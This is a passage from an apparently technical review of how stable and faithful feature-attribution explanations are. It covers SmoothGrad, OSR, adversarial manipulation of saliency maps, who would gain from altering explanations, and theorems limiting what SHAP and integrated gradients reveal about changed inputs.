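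Kiourti and colleagues also suspect a trade-off between stability and faithfulness, because SmoothGrad was the second most stable method in their tests and the least faithful. But their measure of faithfulness replaces many pixels at once (half of them, for digits) and compares the fall in score with the sum of the attributions. This suits methods that estimate how much each pixel contributes, such as integrated gradients and gradient times input, better than it suits SmoothGrad, which estimates a slope. Yeh and colleagues recommend comparing the two kinds of method separately for this reason.

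### The network or the explanation method?

According to Baniecki and Biecek, Ghorbani and colleagues' attack worked fundamentally because the neural network itself is vulnerable. There is a good argument for this view in the case of gradient explanations. The network's second derivatives limit how far the gradient can move, and Yeh and colleagues prove that they also limit the gradient's infidelity. If the second derivatives near the input are at most L, the infidelity is at most a constant times L². A less curved network therefore has tighter limits on both, even with the same explanation method.

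Yeh and colleagues tested this on digits by comparing an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one. For gradient times input, max-sensitivity was 2.32 on the ordinary network and 0.21 on the robust one, and infidelity was 2.42 and 0.36, respectively. This seems to conflict with the test by Levine and colleagues, in which adversarial training hardly made saliency maps more stable. However, Levine and colleagues searched for the worst change and compared pixel rankings, whereas Yeh and colleagues tried 50 random changes and measured distances between attributions. Yeh and colleagues cannot have scaled these attributions to length 1, because two attributions of length 1 are at most 2 apart and they measured 2.32. Part of the improvement may therefore just mean that the robust network has smaller gradients.

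Kiourti and colleagues want a test that judges the explanation method alone, and they object that even small random noise can change the model's prediction. When they added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.04 to their example image, the model classified only about 25 of 1,000 noisy copies correctly. Networks usually classify images correctly under much more random noise than this, so the image was probably close to a decision boundary. The example therefore does not show how often auditors will run into the problem.

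Their alternative, Output Similarity-based Robustness (OSR), compares explanations only for inputs that the network scores similarly:

OSR(x) = average of ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖₂ over inputs x′ with |S(x) − S(x′)| ≤ τ and ‖x − x′‖₂ ≤ r

S is the score of the predicted class, τ is the largest allowed difference in score, and a lower OSR means a more stable explanation. Kiourti and colleagues produce suitable inputs by training a generative network on about 1,500 copies of each image. Training takes 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image.

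The evaluation of OSR covered eight attribution methods on digits, CIFAR-10 images and chest X-rays. Each dataset had one properly trained network and one whose training stopped after one or two passes through the data. Their respective accuracies were 99.1% and about 69% for digits, 83.9% and 56.9% for CIFAR-10, and 94.5% and 76.5% for X-rays. OSR ranked the attribution methods in the same order for both networks, but the older measure by Bhatt and colleagues, which is based on nearby data points, did not. On CIFAR-10, for example, the older measure ranked integrated gradients last for the well-trained network and fourth for the other.

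The constant ranking that Kiourti and colleagues hoped for is weak evidence that OSR measures the right thing. As they define it, OSR does not scale the attributions, so a method that always produces large numbers would rank badly for every network. This cannot fully explain the constant ranking, because the older measure uses the same distance and its rankings changed.

The inputs may also be less similar than the definition suggests. Kiourti and colleagues deliberately chose a high τ, and their published examples use a τ of 5. If the other scores stay the same, lowering the predicted class's score by 5 divides its odds by about 150. The formula they give for training the generative network also penalises score reductions smaller than τ but not larger ones, which pushes the scores apart even though the aim is to keep them close.

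The more general objection is that an attacker can use any input, including ones that OSR leaves out. This is true, but requiring similar scores would not exclude the strongest explanation attacks. Dombrowski and colleagues replaced whole saliency maps while hardly changing the network's outputs. OSR would probably miss such an input because it averages over generated images, and one very bad case hardly affects an average. OSR is reasonable for comparing methods on ordinary inputs, but a low OSR doesn't mean that an attack will fail.

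### Who gains from changing only the explanation?

A rare failure can be enough for an attacker, but it may matter little to an auditor who cares mainly about typical inputs. In one of the CIFAR-10 tests by Huang and colleagues, about 1 in 120 million random perturbations changed the explanation drastically. At that rate, camera noise would produce such a change less than once every 300 years in a clinic that processed 1,000 scans a day. The clinic can ignore this risk unless someone has a reason to search for the perturbation.

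The loan applicant has an obvious reason to turn a refusal into an approval, but usually gains nothing from changing the reasons given for a refusal. An exception might be an applicant who wants to contest the decision, who could adjust a few harmless answers to try to make the explanation attribute the refusal to their age or another legally protected feature. To discredit the hospital's software supplier, a competitor might submit scans that produce absurd highlights. Outsiders have a clearer motive to manipulate the explanation when they want to hide an evasion attack, but then the decision changes too.

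Whoever provides an explanation may have the strongest motive to change only the explanation. A lender whose model uses a protected feature, for example, would prefer explanations that mention income. But the lender controls the model and the explanation method, so it does not need to search for perturbations of an applicant's form.

Baniecki and Biecek describe the attacker's main goal as deceiving the person who receives the explanation, and call this a real threat for systems that help judges make bail decisions. The attack in the work they cite for this example replaces the explanation method and leaves the input unchanged. They present bail as a setting where deception would do harm, not as a case where it has happened. Criminals have used evasion, however. Fraudsters wore masks and wigs to get past ID.me.

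An unstable explanation can mislead people who apply it to other inputs, even without an attacker. Günther and colleagues observe that a doctor may take a SHAP explanation to show what would happen if the patient's highlighted value changed, which is a claim about an input the model has not yet seen.

### What an attribution reveals about changed inputs

Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether an attribution can support such claims at all. In their setup, a user sees the attribution for one feature and must decide between two possibilities, such as the score rising or falling as the feature increases. The table shows why this can be difficult, using three single-feature models at the input x = 2 with a baseline of 0.

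| Model | Score | Attribution | Gradient | Change in score if x rises to 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x/2 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.25 |
| B | 2x up to x = 1, then 3 − x | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| C | −x | −2 | −1 | −0.5 |

Completeness requires the attribution to equal S(2) − S(0). Models A and B therefore get the same attribution, although their scores move in opposite directions. B and C behave identically near x = 2 but get attributions with opposite signs. The attribution depends on the score at the baseline, which has nothing to do with the user's question.

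The theorem generalises this example. Take any rule for choosing between the two possibilities from the attribution alone. Find its lowest probability of being right among all models of the first kind, and its lowest among all models of the second kind. These two probabilities add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves. The theorem has three main conditions:

1. The attribution method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both requirements.
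2. The baseline includes values outside the range of changes that the user asks about.
3. The possible models include ones that behave in either of the two ways near the input and are made up of linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks with ReLUs of a reasonable size can do this.

If the user knows that the model is linear, the third condition fails and these attributions are reliable. The theorem also does not cover the plain gradient, which correctly describes the effect of sufficiently small input changes. How small they must be depends on the model's curvature, which cannot be determined from a single gradient.

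The theorem limits how much a user can infer from attributions that satisfy completeness and linearity. Caraker and colleagues incorrectly describe it as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist, but SHAP and integrated gradients have both.

The theorem concerns the worst possible models, and training might rarely produce them. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a simple family of curves with one random coefficient, the sign of a complete and linear attribution is wrong in 25% to 50% of cases. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and ran the networks on the changed inputs to find the right answers. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all of these tests. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but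 no method did well on images. The image tests treated single pixels as features, which few users would ask about, so the tabular results are more relevant in practice.

A stability check would not have detected these failures. If x increases from 2 to 2.1, model B's attribution falls only from 1 to 0.9. An auditor would call the attribution stable, but a user who read it as advice to increase x would lower the score.

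Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the change in question by querying the model directly. They prove that this works for models whose slope has a known limit. In one of their examples, the slope is at most 1 and the user wants to know whether changing a group of features by up to 5% can alter the output by more than 1%. Their formula implies that five random queries would detect such an effect in one feature more than 90% of the time. Ten features would require roughly 20,000 queries, because the queries needed grow exponentially with the number of features.

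Other researchers have since looked for ways around the result. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features. Günther and colleagues (last revised 30 November 2026) instead extend the negative results to more kinds of explanation. They call an explanation informative if, for a random sample of other inputs, it can rule out some pattern of predictions that the prediction being explained leaves possible on its own.

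By this standard, a gradient is uninformative if the user knows only that the model is differentiable. Knowing a limit on the slope does not help, because the gradient could still change completely just beyond the input, but knowing a limit on how fast the gradient changes makes it informative. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative if the depth has a known limit. No finite number of explanations makes an uninformative method informative.

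A counterfactual explanation is informative even for very complex models if it is guaranteed to be the closest input with a different label, because every closer input must have the original label. Practical searches, including DeepFool, do not provide this guarantee. Without it, a counterfactual shows only the label of one other input.

These results are for tabular data and concern what a user can conclude with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave open whether a user could draw probable conclusions from many explanations. Their standard is also easy to meet, because ruling out some behaviour in a tiny region around the input is enough.

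They also prove that a gradient becomes informative if the user knows that it is stable around the input in question, even without a limit for the whole model. This is a good reason to measure explanation sensitivity even when no attacker is involved. But the result requires a proven limit on how much the gradient changes near the input, which a test on 50 random points cannot provide.
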